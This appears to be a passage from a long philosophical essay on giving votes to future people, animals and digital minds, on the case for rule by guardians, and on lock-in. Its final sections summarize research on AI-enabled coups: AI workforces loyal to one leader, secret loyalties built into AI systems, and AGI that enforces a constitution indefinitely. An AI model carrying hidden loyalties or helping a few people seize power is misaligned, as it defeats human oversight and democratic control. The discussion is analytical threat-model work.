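So the same votes produce guardian rule if a few people cast them and ordinary majority rule if everyone does. A large body of proxies with varied opinions would be harder to capture than nine people, but the living still could not outvote it.

### When the decision settles who will exist

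Stakes are harder to measure when a decision affects who is born. In a chapter of the volume Bowman edited, Gustaf Arrhenius imagines that each possible future person has a "guardian angel" who votes for whatever is best for that person, with a weight equal to the person's stake. To do this, the angel must know whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing, which philosophers dispute.

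Suppose the assembly must choose between a small colony and a crowded one. The small colony would have 1,000 future settlers with excellent lives, worth 100 units of well-being each. The crowded one would have a million different settlers with lives barely worth living, worth one unit each. The 500 founders are already alive, and each would be 90 units worse off in the crowded colony.

If existing can be better than not existing, each angel votes for the colony in which the person she represents will live. The small colony gets 100,000 units of weight from the angels and 45,000 from the founders, while the crowded colony gets a million and wins. As with the procedure Tännsjö considered, the result matches total utilitarianism. Arrhenius points out that it therefore implies Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living are better than a smaller number of excellent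 ones.

If existing can be neither better nor worse than not existing, the possible settlers have nothing at stake, so their angels are indifferent and the founders unanimously choose the small colony. Arrhenius thinks this view would probably leave present people in charge, since most people in the further future will exist only if we make certain choices.

Both answers have troubling implications, particularly for digital minds. Under the first, a company that could build a trillion happy minds would have a trillion votes for its plan before it had built any of them. Under the second, a company could plan to build a million minds that would suffer constantly, and their angels would have no grounds for voting against it. The assembly could not fairly choose between the answers by a vote, because the choice determines how much weight the angels have.

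Arrhenius says we could treat the first result as a reason to reject this kind of representation, or as a new argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. Most people will probably find it easier to reject the representation. He also points out that influence could take forms other than a vote, such as a veto or a right to take part in the debate or make proposals.

### Minds that multiply

Digital minds, unlike future people, could multiply before an election. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software is quick and easy to copy exactly, so the number of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population does in centuries. They would also take few resources to sustain, since they need no food or housing. In one of the paper's hypothetical comparisons, the energy that supports one human for a month supports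 ten digital minds for a year. With enough hardware, digital minds could probably think thousands of times faster than we do, so they might experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

Some might also be what Shulman and Bostrom call super-beneficiaries, beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They suggest that evolution gave us stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much. An engineer could build minds whose pleasures are as intense as our worst pains. If well-being means getting what you want, the engineer could also build a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars.

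In *Questions about and Objections to* the paper, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse one digital mind having a stronger claim than any human with many digital minds having a stronger claim together. The difference matters for voting because a rule of one vote each protects humans from a single super-beneficiary but not from a billion ordinary copies, while a rule that weights votes by stakes protects them from neither. Weighting by stakes might not even protect humans from insects. Shulman and Bostrom think insects may already exceed humanity in total capacity for welfare if small minds produce more welfare than large ones from the same resources.

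Digital minds would have to be counted before they could vote. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) projects that there could be billions by 2050, though the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He counts systems with visible traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, without claiming that they are moral patients. One model on one cluster of chips might power a hundred virtual friends, and it is unclear whether that makes one voter or a hundred. Shiller mostly counts the roles that users see, which is reasonable for a forecast but would be easy to exploit in an election.

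### Outvoting ten million people

Suppose a country with ten million voters gives every digital mind one vote. It holds a referendum on a mining tax, which 5.2 million people support and 4.8 million oppose. A mine owner has a digital mind that sincerely agrees with him about the tax. He needs 400,001 copies of it to win. If running each copy long enough to register and vote costs $5, he can defeat the tax for about $2 million. For about $50 million, he could defeat it even if all ten million people supported it.

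He has not bribed or threatened anyone, and each copy votes sincerely, so laws against buying votes would not obviously stop him. His opponents could make copies too, but then the side with more hardware would win. If his digital mind favoured the tax, he could look for one that did not, or edit its beliefs as OpenMind edits Emma's.

Weighting votes by stakes would make things worse. The owner could announce that he will delete every copy if the tax passes. Each copy would then have its whole future at stake, while most human voters would have only a little money at stake, so he could win with far fewer copies.

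In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively conclude that once people can manufacture loyal supporters for any cause, a democracy will have to change its one-person-one-vote rule or control the creation of new minds. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, an online reply, questions the whole approach, arguing that the paper's list of propositions tries to adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that its basic categories may not fit digital minds. The difficulty of counting voters supports this objection, but a country with such minds would still need some rule about their votes.

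### What each remedy gives up

Shulman and Bostrom test rules for digital minds by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. They suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves, we might require each person to share one vote with their duplicates. Under that rule, the mine owner and his 400,001 copies would have one vote in total.

This gives up equality between individuals. A copy that has lived its own life for thirty years would still have a tiny fraction of its neighbour's vote. In the volume Bowman edited, Axel Gosseries warns that reducing the weight of elderly people's votes could convey that they are worth less, and Emma's copies might reasonably take their reduced votes the same way. If the original had to share its vote, OpenMind could practically disenfranchise Emma by copying her a million times against her will. The mine owner might also get round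 the rule by making minds that differ slightly but agree about the tax.

A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of how democracy could work with copied human minds, would instead let copies vote only after they have had time to diverge from the original. Another replies that people could design copies that never diverge. A waiting period would at least make the mine owner pay to run his copies for years before they could vote.

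A state could limit the creation of new minds by setting quotas or requiring their makers to post a bond that covers the minds' needs. Every existing mind could then have a full vote. The limits would restrict some reproductive freedom and perhaps prevent a great many good lives. The state would also have to inspect privately owned computers. To protect privacy, Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that reports any crime and then discards its memories of the visit. They would also consider limiting the political power of illegally made copies, but this would punish the copies for what their maker did.

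A government that issues permits for creating minds could approve the minds likely to vote for it, packing the electorate as effectively as the mine owner, though more slowly. Limits on copying would also leave open how much weight to give the hundred trillion future people.

A constitution could divide votes into fixed blocs, giving living humans 60%, proxies for future people 20%, and proxies for animals and digital minds 10% each, whatever their numbers. Nobody could then gain votes by copying digital minds, and the living would keep a majority. But proxies for future people would have no more votes when a disaster threatened a trillion of them than when it threatened a thousand. There is no principled reason to choose 20% rather than 5%, and living people would presumably make that choice.

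A bloc's share of the votes is also a poor guide to its power. In Brighouse and Fleurbaey's example, a voter with one vote faces three others with two votes each, and so has a seventh of the votes but can never change the result. By contrast, a united bloc of 20% wins whenever just over 37.5% of the other votes side with it, so it could often decide the result when humans disagree.

A cap would let a group's weight grow in proportion to its stakes, but only up to a ceiling. Weights would then be proportional except where the numbers are largest. Brighouse and Fleurbaey might accept that, since they treat proportionality as a guideline rather than an exact formula. The ceiling would have to be strict, though. Even if we weighted living and future people by the square roots of their numbers, the living would have only about 0.9% of the votes on the estimate of 10^14 future people.

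Instead of votes, a constitution could guarantee each group a minimum share of resources or standard of treatment. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. They think a total utilitarian would find the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might also be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich. Wealth can be divided, so 0.01% of an enormous amount may be plenty, whereas 0.01% of the votes is nearly worthless in an election because the majority takes the whole decision. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest minimums for individuals, starting with access to "at least a fantastically good life" for everybody.

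Minimums could protect hens from humans as well as humans from digital minds. A hen that has enough space and a decent life loses nothing by having no vote. But without a vote, Emma would lose the say she most plausibly has a right to, and so would humans if digital minds came to govern them.

A minimum also lasts only as long as those in power respect it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that protecting humans and animals indefinitely would be difficult once digital minds outnumbered them. One approach they mention is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They worry that designing minds to consent may be wrong. They reply that programmers have to give a mind some preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good results, but the mine owner could make the same argument about his copies.

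## The argument for letting a few decide

If minimum standards for hens and humans depend on whoever holds power, one response is to give power to a few people who would respect those standards more reliably. Hardly any political philosophers recommend guardian rule, but Halstead (2016), in *High Stakes Instrumentalism*, argues that nearly all democratic theorists hold views that could commit them to something like it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

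- If only an undemocratic procedure would prevent a severe injustice, we ought to use it.
- Democracies routinely commit severe injustices.
- Some available undemocratic procedure would avoid them.
- So democracies ought to make extensive use of undemocratic procedures.

He tries to show that almost every leading democratic theorist accepts the rule about severe injustice, and he argues at length that democracies routinely commit such injustice. He does not try to show that an undemocratic procedure would do better, and says he is unsure whether it would. The conclusion does not follow without that claim, so he is not defending rule by guardians.

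### An exception most democrats make

Some theorists value democracy only for its results, and would give it up if something else worked better. Halstead finds that most of those who think people have a right to an equal say, whatever they do with it, hold a mixed view, on which other considerations can sometimes override that right. Thomas Christiano would let majorities settle how to share wealth once everyone has enough, but allows undemocratic institutions to protect liberal rights and an economic minimum. Joshua Cohen says political equality normally overrides other considerations, "apart from the most fundamental requirements of justice". Many democracies already work this way. In the United States, for example, unelected judges would block a law that stopped Hindus from practising their religion, even if most Americans wanted it.

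Halstead calls the shared principle high-stakes instrumentalism. On this principle, if every procedure in one set would produce a severely unjust outcome, and those in another set would not, we ought to choose from the second set. The principle can require democracy, as it does when only elections would stop a junta from starving its people. If a reformed parliament would prevent an injustice as well as a council of experts would, the principle permits either, so anyone who values an equal say can prefer the parliament. It requires guardians only when no democratic procedure would prevent the severe injustice.

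A democrat might accept the exception for humans but not for hens, since Christiano lists only human rights. Halstead replies that any reasonable moral theory gives animals some consideration. We would think a state severely unjust if it let people torture huge numbers of dogs, and pigs are no less able to suffer. This reply seems right, but it is weaker for digital minds, because there is no similar agreement that they matter at all.

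### Injustice as ordinary policy

Theorists who accept the exception tend to assume that rich democracies will rarely need it. Halstead disagrees, citing practices that he thinks are wrong under all or nearly all reasonable moral theories. When he wrote, nine in ten pregnant sows in America lived in crates so small that they could hardly move. One study found that 26% of chickens raised for meat had chronic pain from bone disease. Abolishing such farms would make meat more expensive but would not violate anyone's rights.

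He cites a risk of more than 1% that greenhouse gases will warm the planet by over 6°C, and points out that many democracies missed even the modest targets of the Kyoto Protocol. Even under strongly nationalist theories of justice, a country may not impose massive harm on outsiders or future generations.

His other examples include drug laws, the war on terror, foreign aid and border controls. In Florida, selling ten grams of ecstasy carried a minimum sentence of three years, although by one estimate the drug causes acute harm once in 10,000 uses and horse riding once in 350 rides. Readers who reject the example of border controls can still accept the argument about moral patients, which depends only on the examples of farms and the climate.

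The case for guardians also depends on whether voters are responsible for these injustices. Halstead's test is whether a policy would change if the majority clearly changed its mind. He thinks it probably would in all his examples, though he allows that special interests may distort policy on animals and the climate. The referendums on farming support him in Switzerland but less so in California, where voters went further than their legislature. The case is therefore strongest where voters have had a direct choice and rejected the reform.

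### What a better procedure would have to do

A small group might not avoid these injustices either. As Halstead words his principle, it applies only if the undemocratic procedure would not itself produce a severe injustice. The settlement's council of nine might ban battery cages but also let owners delete digital workers who can suffer. It would then prevent one severe injustice and produce another, so the principle would not support appointing it. We could amend the principle to favour whichever procedure does less harm, but then we would have to compare the harms, and a mixed theorist would want to count the loss of an equal say among them.

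Halstead allows the procedure to vary from one decision to the next. The assembly could let the nine decide about hens and keep decisions about digital workers for itself. But it would need to know in advance which questions each body would get wrong.

Existing governments without free elections give the claim little support. Democracies did better than autocracies on the measures of concern for future generations described earlier, and Schmidt and Barrett note that even defenders of authoritarian climate policy often admit that such governments have a poor environmental record. The essay *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) argues that the type of regime is not the main constraint on climate policy, because businesses that profit from carbon can capture democracies and autocracies alike. *Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes* finds that autocracies differ in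 how much effort they put into climate policy, and that fossil fuel wealth and constraints on rulers jointly shape this effort. The evidence is incomplete, though, and *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change* (2024) points to a notable gap in research on climate politics in authoritarian countries, even as those countries contribute a growing amount to global emissions.

Animals have not obviously done better under unelected rulers either. In China, which has no competitive national elections, a company has built a 26-storey pig farm.

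Few autocrats have claimed to serve all moral patients, so their record is only weak evidence against rule by guardians, though it doesn't support such rule either.

Courts and expert agencies inside democracies are more promising. Halstead asks why democrats who trust judges to protect religious freedom should not also trust experts to set drug policy. For some policies, perhaps they should. But elected politicians usually choose the judges, and a legislature can normally abolish an agency it has created. Such bodies are therefore useful when a majority is careless or wants protection from its own impulses, but they can do much less to protect animals such as hens from a majority determined to have cheap eggs.

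### Juries, lifeguards and bosses

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, offers an argument that does not depend entirely on results. He imagines three juries that find a defendant guilty. The first paid no attention during the trial, the second convicts because its members believe bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third convicts because the defendant is a Muslim. He argues that it would be wrong to enforce any of these verdicts, even if the defendant were guilty. From this he infers what he calls the competence principle, that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision made incompetently or unreasonably.

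Brennan thinks the principle applies to voters as well as juries, because elections also have serious effects on people who cannot opt out. He would therefore restrict voting to citizens who can demonstrate competence, a moderate form of epistocracy, or rule by those who know. Millions of people might still vote, far more than in a council of nine, but his reasoning gives would-be guardians a useful argument. They can say that a majority that decided the hens' fate without considering them was as careless as the inattentive jury. Cruz used a similar jury to argue that legislatures should hear evidence about animals' interests, whereas Brennan uses his to argue for excluding some voters.

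The same principle would apply to the guardians. Brennan says we could not justify enforcing a careless verdict by pointing out that the jury had handled its other cases well. If the nine declared, without weighing the evidence, that digital workers feel nothing, their expertise on hens would not excuse them.

Critics doubt that anyone could fairly choose who is competent. *The Democratic Duty to Educate Oneself* accepts that people have a right to a competent electorate, but argues that no idea of political competence could win reasonable agreement, so voter exams are illegitimate. On this view, the right gives each citizen a duty to learn about politics. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* (2020) argues that restricting the vote cannot guarantee a competent decision. Someone who passes an exam can still vote on a whim. The paper would put more of the burden on parties,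 since voters can easily choose competently if all the parties are sound.

David Estlund's objection is that expertise does not give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may know exactly what I should eat, but she has no right to make me eat it. Estlund argues that political power needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view, roughly those of reasonable people, and that reasonable people will disagree about who is wise enough to rule. Brennan replies that voters face the same challenge. In an electorate of *n* people, each of my fellow citizens has 1/*n* of the power to choose who governs me, and I can ask what entitles them to even that much. He concedes that epistocracy seems to fail Estlund's test, but thinks universal suffrage is the greater injustice.

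Estlund's objection is available only to people who can accept or reject a ruler. A hen has no opinion about who should rule, but it needs someone to open its cage. Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, describes a similar case. A boat full of refugees sinks near a beach, and only a few of the sunbathers, the lifeguards, are trained to organise a rescue. He argues that the others have a duty to help if the burden is reasonable, and that they have a duty to obey the lifeguards because they can help effectively only by following them. The fact that nobody elected the lifeguards would hardly justify refusing.

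This analogy supports guardianship about as well as any could, because the duty to obey exists for the sake of those in danger. But everyone on the beach can see that people are drowning and agrees about what would count as saving them. The lifeguards' authority also ends when the last refugee is ashore. Guardians of the long-term future would have to decide who was in danger and what would help, and their task might never end.

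Arneson anticipates the point about time in another example. Five people are roped together on a mountain, and only three are experienced climbers. He thinks those three should decide the route, even if the mountain were so tall that the descent took a lifetime. But the climbers have a record of leading people to safety, and a bad choice could kill them too because they are on the same rope. The nine would have no such record and would not share the fate of a caged hen or a deleted worker.

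Arneson agrees with Estlund that experts have no right to rule, though for a different reason. He thinks power should go to whoever would produce the best results. Even if experts passed better laws, giving everyone a vote might do more good overall, for instance by encouraging public spirit. On this view, the nine's wisdom does not entitle them to office. The assembly could still appoint them because it expects them to govern well, so we still need to know whether they would.

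### Does anybody know enough?

The Condorcet jury theorem is a common defence of large electorates. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer, and each of 1,001 voters, judging independently, has a 55% chance of getting it right. The majority of these voters will be right about 99.9% of the time, while the majority of nine experts who each have a 70% chance will be right only about 90% of the time. But if each ordinary voter has a 45% chance, the majority of the 1,001 will be wrong about 99.9% of the time, and even mediocre experts would do much better.

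Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that most voters reach the 50% threshold on many important issues, including threats to human survival. They add that the best option is often not on the ballot. The independence of voters' judgments is also doubtful when the question concerns hens. Most voters like cheap eggs and have never been inside a battery farm, so their mistakes will tend to go the same way, and adding more voters does little to cancel them. A panel of experts might avoid that bias, but could share others if its members all studied under the same few teachers.

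Schmidt and Barrett describe a trade-off between competence and diversity. A diverse group can outperform experts because somebody is more likely to notice an improvement when the rest are stuck, but only if all its members are competent enough. If laypeople fall below that level on questions about the distant future, experts should decide. But perhaps nobody is very competent on such questions and experts are hardly better than anyone else, which Schmidt and Barrett think might strengthen the case for diverse crowds. It would strengthen the case only if the crowd were at least slightly better than chance, because a thousand people guessing at random are no more likely to be right than one.

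Questions about moral status are partly factual, and experts know relevant facts that the public does not. In 2021 a team led by Jonathan Birch reviewed more than 300 scientific studies for the British government and concluded that octopuses, crabs and lobsters are sentient. Parliament then included these animals in a new law on animal sentience. The experts improved the law as advisers, without having the power to make it.

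Specialists have also made terrible mistakes about who can suffer. Into the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that newborns barely felt pain. In 1985 a premature baby, Jeffrey Lawson, had heart surgery after receiving a drug that paralysed him but did not relieve pain. His mother found out later and campaigned for change, as did some doctors. She had no medical training, but she was right about newborn pain, and research eventually changed the practice.

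Philosophers disagree about the moral side of the question, even though they might seem better qualified to answer it. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 65% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that fish are conscious, and about 39% said the same of some future AI systems. If we picked nine of these philosophers at random for a council, the chance that most of them thought future AI systems could be conscious would be only about one in four, and what happened to the digital workers would depend heavily on who was picked.

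Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that 60% of ethicists thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. This might be because studying ethics improves people's judgement about animals, or because people who already care about animals go into ethics. But the ethicists were not clearly less likely to have eaten meat at their last evening meal. A council member's sincere opinions may therefore be a weaker guide than we would like to what she would do in office.

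We can't settle the matter by scoring experts and the public against the right answers, because they disagree about what the right answers are. We can check a doctor's forecasts against what happens to her patients, but we have no comparable way to check a claim that a program feels nothing.

### Who would end up in charge

Arneson sees the same difficulty in picking rulers by examination. A neutral test could measure knowledge of public affairs and skill at planning, but people can use both for bad ends, and nobody knows how to write a neutral test of moral judgement. The alternative is to put a party with the right principles in power. He calls this the Bolshevik strategy and says it has a horrible record.

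From 1921 to 1928, the Bolsheviks ruled a country of small farmers and kept economic policy fairly relaxed. In Stephen Cohen's biography of Nikolai Bukharin, which Arneson cites, Bukharin wanted to keep private farming, industrialise slowly and allow wide cultural freedom, but not political freedom. After 1928 the regime brutally forced peasants into collective farms. Arneson uses the contrast to show that some dictatorships are much worse than others, and says the real Bukharin may have been less admirable than Cohen's portrait of him. But the peasants could not vote for Bukharin even if they preferred him. Once a party has abolished elections, its most humane members can gain power only by winning struggles inside the party, and they may be unusually bad at that.

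Arneson also imagines a party that protects free speech, freedom of conscience and personal property, and gives priority to the worst off, but denies people the vote. The idea is consistent, but the problem is making sure that this party takes power rather than one that only claims to share its aims.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 groups try to seize power in the name of all moral patients. Twenty are sincere, and eighty want power for themselves. The sincere groups refuse to lie or kill, so each has a 5% chance of success, compared with 10% for each of the others. On average, one sincere group and eight insincere ones will succeed, so the sincere groups' share falls from one in five of those that try to one in nine of those that succeed.

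It would help if the assembly appointed the nine, because they would not have to fight for office. The assembly could interview candidates and read what they had written about animals. But the nine would choose their own successors, and ambitious settlers would soon learn to express whatever views about hens would get them chosen.

### Protectors and forest guards

States have often appointed officials to look after people or places with no political voice. In 1837 a committee of the British House of Commons condemned the treatment of indigenous peoples in the colonies and recommended protectors for Aboriginal people in Australia. The government sent a chief protector and four assistants to what is now Victoria. They had little power to stop settlers from taking land, and the scheme ended in 1849.

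Later protectors had far more power and did far more damage. A Queensland law of 1897 let officials move Aboriginal people to reserves. Protectors, often local policemen, controlled where people worked and later their wages too. In Western Australia, a law of 1905 made the chief protector the legal guardian of every Aboriginal child under sixteen, including children with living parents. A national inquiry concluded in 1997 that between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children were forcibly removed from their families between about 1910 and 1970. In 2019 Queensland agreed to pay A$190 million to settle a claim over wages it had withheld.

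These protectors answered to governments that settlers elected, so their record is better evidence of what happens when wards cannot dismiss their guardian than of what happens when guardians override a majority. Many Aboriginal people explained what was wrong. In 1938 activists held a Day of Mourning in Sydney and demanded full citizen rights, but the protection system lasted for decades more. Hens could not make such a protest, and a company could train its digital workers not to make one.

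In 2009 Kenya's government gave the Ogiek, a people who have traditionally lived in the Mau Forest by hunting and gathering, thirty days to leave. It said it was protecting the forest, an important source of water. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled in 2017 that Kenya had violated the Ogiek's rights. The court saw no evidence that they were the main cause of the forest's decline, which it blamed on encroachment by other groups, the government's release of forest land for settlement, and ill-advised logging licences.

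Evicting people can help the animals it is meant to protect. In the early 1990s Uganda forced the Batwa out of forests where mountain gorillas live, leaving many of them landless. Gorilla numbers have since grown, though veterinary care and tourist money probably deserve much of the credit. Even a competent guardian of animals may therefore treat people badly if it does not have to answer to them. The nine might treat the settlers this way if they decided that hens needed the settlers' land.

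### When safety comes first

Even people who distrust guardians often accept strong government in an emergency. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, Mittiga (2021) builds a theory of legitimacy around this. A government has "foundational" legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. It has "contingent" legitimacy if it uses its power in ways its subjects can accept. The standard for contingent legitimacy has changed over time. Robert Filmer thought rulers should trace their descent from Adam, whereas most people in modern democracies want elections and rights.

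In normal times a government can keep people safe while respecting rights and holding elections. Mittiga argues that when it can't do both, safety comes first, because nobody can enjoy rights or elections in a society that has collapsed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, democracies delayed elections and restricted movement, often without losing their legitimacy. He thinks climate change is, or may soon become, dangerous enough to justify similar powers. He worries that democratic procedures may prevent action that safety requires, as when voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax. He offers his argument as a warning and hopes governments will act early enough to avoid needing such powers.

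Mittiga also says emergency powers should be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the crisis requires. In the television version of *The Handmaid's Tale*, a commander boasts that his regime cut carbon emissions by 78% in three years. Mittiga says no environmental achievement could make a regime that enslaves women legitimate.

The limits are sensible, but somebody has to apply them. When Chile's government declared an emergency during protests in 2019, it said that the protesters threatened public safety. Mittiga thinks the government was the real threat and could have calmed the protests peacefully. He may well be right, but the government claiming the powers disagreed, and its control of the army let it act on its own judgment.

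The evidence on autocracies makes it hard to show that authoritarian climate policy would be necessary or likely to succeed. ZNetwork's *Eco Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy* disagrees with Mittiga and argues that Western states have failed on climate change because they are not democratic enough. Some of the evidence about captured legislatures fits this claim, but the claim does not explain why voters themselves have rejected carbon taxes.

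Duration is another problem. The Roman Senate regularly reviewed a dictator's powers, and most people tolerated pandemic rules partly because they expected them to end. Climate change will last for centuries, and the long-term future will always be at stake. Schmidt and Barrett warn that a government that effectively declares a permanent emergency could become a lasting tyranny or fix bad values in place.

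Mittiga's argument also concerns the safety of citizens, so it barely applies to animals. A country can be safe for its citizens while hens suffer on its farms. He does suggest that ideas of acceptable power may change again. People might come to think that a government is legitimate only if it gives future people formal standing, or that human rights depend on a right to exist that all living things share. But this would happen because the public had changed its mind, and it would then have less need of guardians.

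### Behind the veil of ignorance

John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it, including their class, talents and generation. He argued that they would insist on equal basic liberties, among them an equal right to vote. Porter and Gibbons reply that people behind this "veil of ignorance" would also worry about existential catastrophes, which would wipe out humanity or condemn it to permanent oppression. Toby Ord puts the risk of such a catastrophe in the next century at about one in six. Since people behind the veil might belong to any generation, they would want earlier generations to have reduced the danger.

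Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always does this best, because voters are often ignorant or irrational about politics, and because elections reward short-term thinking. They compare the choice to betting on several horse races without time to study the field. Democracy is like a horse with obvious injuries. A bettor who sees them has reason to doubt that it will win every race, even though the other horses might be in worse shape.

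They conclude that people behind the veil have *some* reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice. Other considerations might outweigh that reason, such as Rawls's argument that equal political liberty supports citizens' self-respect. Instead, they propose "political experimentalism", which would let societies try some non-democratic systems. A society might give more power to well-informed voters, or choose its legislators by lot. It would have to keep Rawls's other liberties, and any political inequality would have to benefit those with less power.

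Rawls allowed for devices such as judicial review, so a defender could leave existential risk to the people who write the constitution. Porter and Gibbons answer that existing constitutions vary widely, yet most democracies do almost nothing about existential risk. That is a reason to consider alternatives to democracy, but they admit that they don't know which system would do better, and they don't recommend one.

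The argument also covers fewer beings than guardians would want. Rawls's choosers represent people who can form a sense of justice and a plan of life. Future people will have these abilities, and a digital mind like Emma could too, but hens do not. Someone behind the veil who cared only about the people she might be could accept battery farms without hesitation.

Experimenting with government is also harder than experimenting with crops. As Porter and Gibbons acknowledge, we cannot wait for an existential catastrophe to see which system prevents it, so we would have to judge each system by how it handles other complex, long-term problems. Somebody must also be able to stop the experiment. A town could let a panel of residents chosen by lot manage its flood defences for ten years, then compare the results with its neighbours' and take the power back. The settlers could not take power back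 from the council of nine, because the charter would let a single settlement keep the council in office.

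## Decisions that cannot be undone

When voters can repeal a bad law, its harm may end. The dilemma is much more serious if premise 3 is correct and some decisions will be impossible or nearly impossible to undo for a very long time. That premise is a forecast, and much of the case for it depends on technology that nobody has built yet.

### Lock-in, persistence and entrenchment

Ordinary persistence is when a rule lasts simply because nobody changes it. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, for example, although an earlier parliament could have switched sides. Entrenchment is a legal device, such as a supermajority rule, that makes a decision hard for later majorities to reverse. Entrenched decisions can still be reversed within a few years, as when the United States wrote a ban on alcohol into its Constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. Lock-in is a much stronger condition than either,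 since it requires change to be extremely hard for a very long time, whatever the cause.

*What is lock-in* reports that the physicist Jess Riedel defined lock-in using Nick Bostrom's term "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Under this definition, values are locked in if the singleton is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as capable as people across most kinds of thinking, and its values never change. This seems too narrow, because several stable powers could divide the world between them and each keep its own values forever.

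"AGI and Lock-in", which Riedel later wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in more broadly. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adopts this definition in its essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. A society could therefore be locked into a cycle of booms and busts. A regime could be locked in even though its rulers are free to change it, because they will never want to. Forethought accepts that the definition has no sharp boundary, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable".

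The settlement charter is clearly entrenched, but it is not locked in as long as the settlers could easily agree to ignore it.

### A constitution that enforces itself

Beckman doubts that one generation can rule a later one, because founders need later people to carry out their wishes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how AGI might remove that need.

Forethought summarizes the argument with a scenario in which a country, company or alliance with no military rival wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It first trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then gives the AGI the means to do so, for instance by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. The systems doing the daily work will learn, and their goals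 might drift, so it regularly reloads the original AGI to check that those goals haven't changed. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret the US Constitution.

Two countries without a common ruler could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way, if each could verify what the other's machines would do.

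The scheme depends most heavily on its first step. If the founders fail to give the AGI the goal they intended, the later steps might preserve a goal that nobody chose. Even if they succeed, if the constitution doesn't cover digital minds, the AGI will have to guess how the founders would have wanted them treated, and the founders may never have thought about it.

Other technologies could remove other sources of change, such as the death of rulers. A digital ruler would not have to die, and medicine might greatly extend the lives of human rulers. Children often reject their parents' values, but the makers of digital minds can choose what those minds want. Forethought thinks a dictatorship might need no secret police if its citizens were designed to support it sincerely. People might also edit their own minds, for example to make their faith or party loyalty unshakeable. Emma's owner already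 edits her beliefs, and a government could do the same to a whole population.

Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for the next 20, then use those 20 years to secure the next 40. Forethought calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such periods, each twice as long as the last, would cover 10,230 years. But the rulers would have to succeed every time, and if each period had a 90% chance of going to plan, the chance that all ten did would be about 35%.

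Sincere rulers might be as tempted as selfish ones to lock in their values. Forethought points out that declining to do so can seem reckless if it means fascists could take over later. The council of nine could reason the same way about settlers who wanted cheap eggs.

### Seizing power with fewer people

Most people who seize a state need a lot of help. In August 1991, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed in three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could make such help unnecessary.

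Davidson and colleagues describe three risk factors for a coup. Institutional leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone, leaving no soldier or clerk in a position to refuse an order. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people then use without suspicion. A few people could gain exclusive access to systems better than any human expert at planning, designing weapons or breaking into computers. Davidson and colleagues think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

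Power could also concentrate without a coup. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores the possibility that AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

A coup may not be permanent, since the new ruler might hold elections or be overthrown. But a ruler who used an AI workforce instead of soldiers to take power could also use it to keep power. AI-enabled coups are therefore a more serious route to guardian rule than the assembly's council of nine, which would need people to carry out its orders. Forethought also expects would-be dictators to be more likely than most people to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

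### Early claims on space

Somebody might gain lasting power peacefully by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. In *How to Make the Future Better*, William MacAskill considers a country or company that uses a temporary lead in technology to claim resources across the solar system. It might gain about a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and could then outgrow all its rivals.

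Claims beyond the solar system might last even longer. Forethought suggests that star systems could be "defence-dominant", meaning much easier to hold than to conquer. Whoever first settled a system could then keep it indefinitely. A finders-keepers rule would favour whichever groups were strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. The owners might later trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

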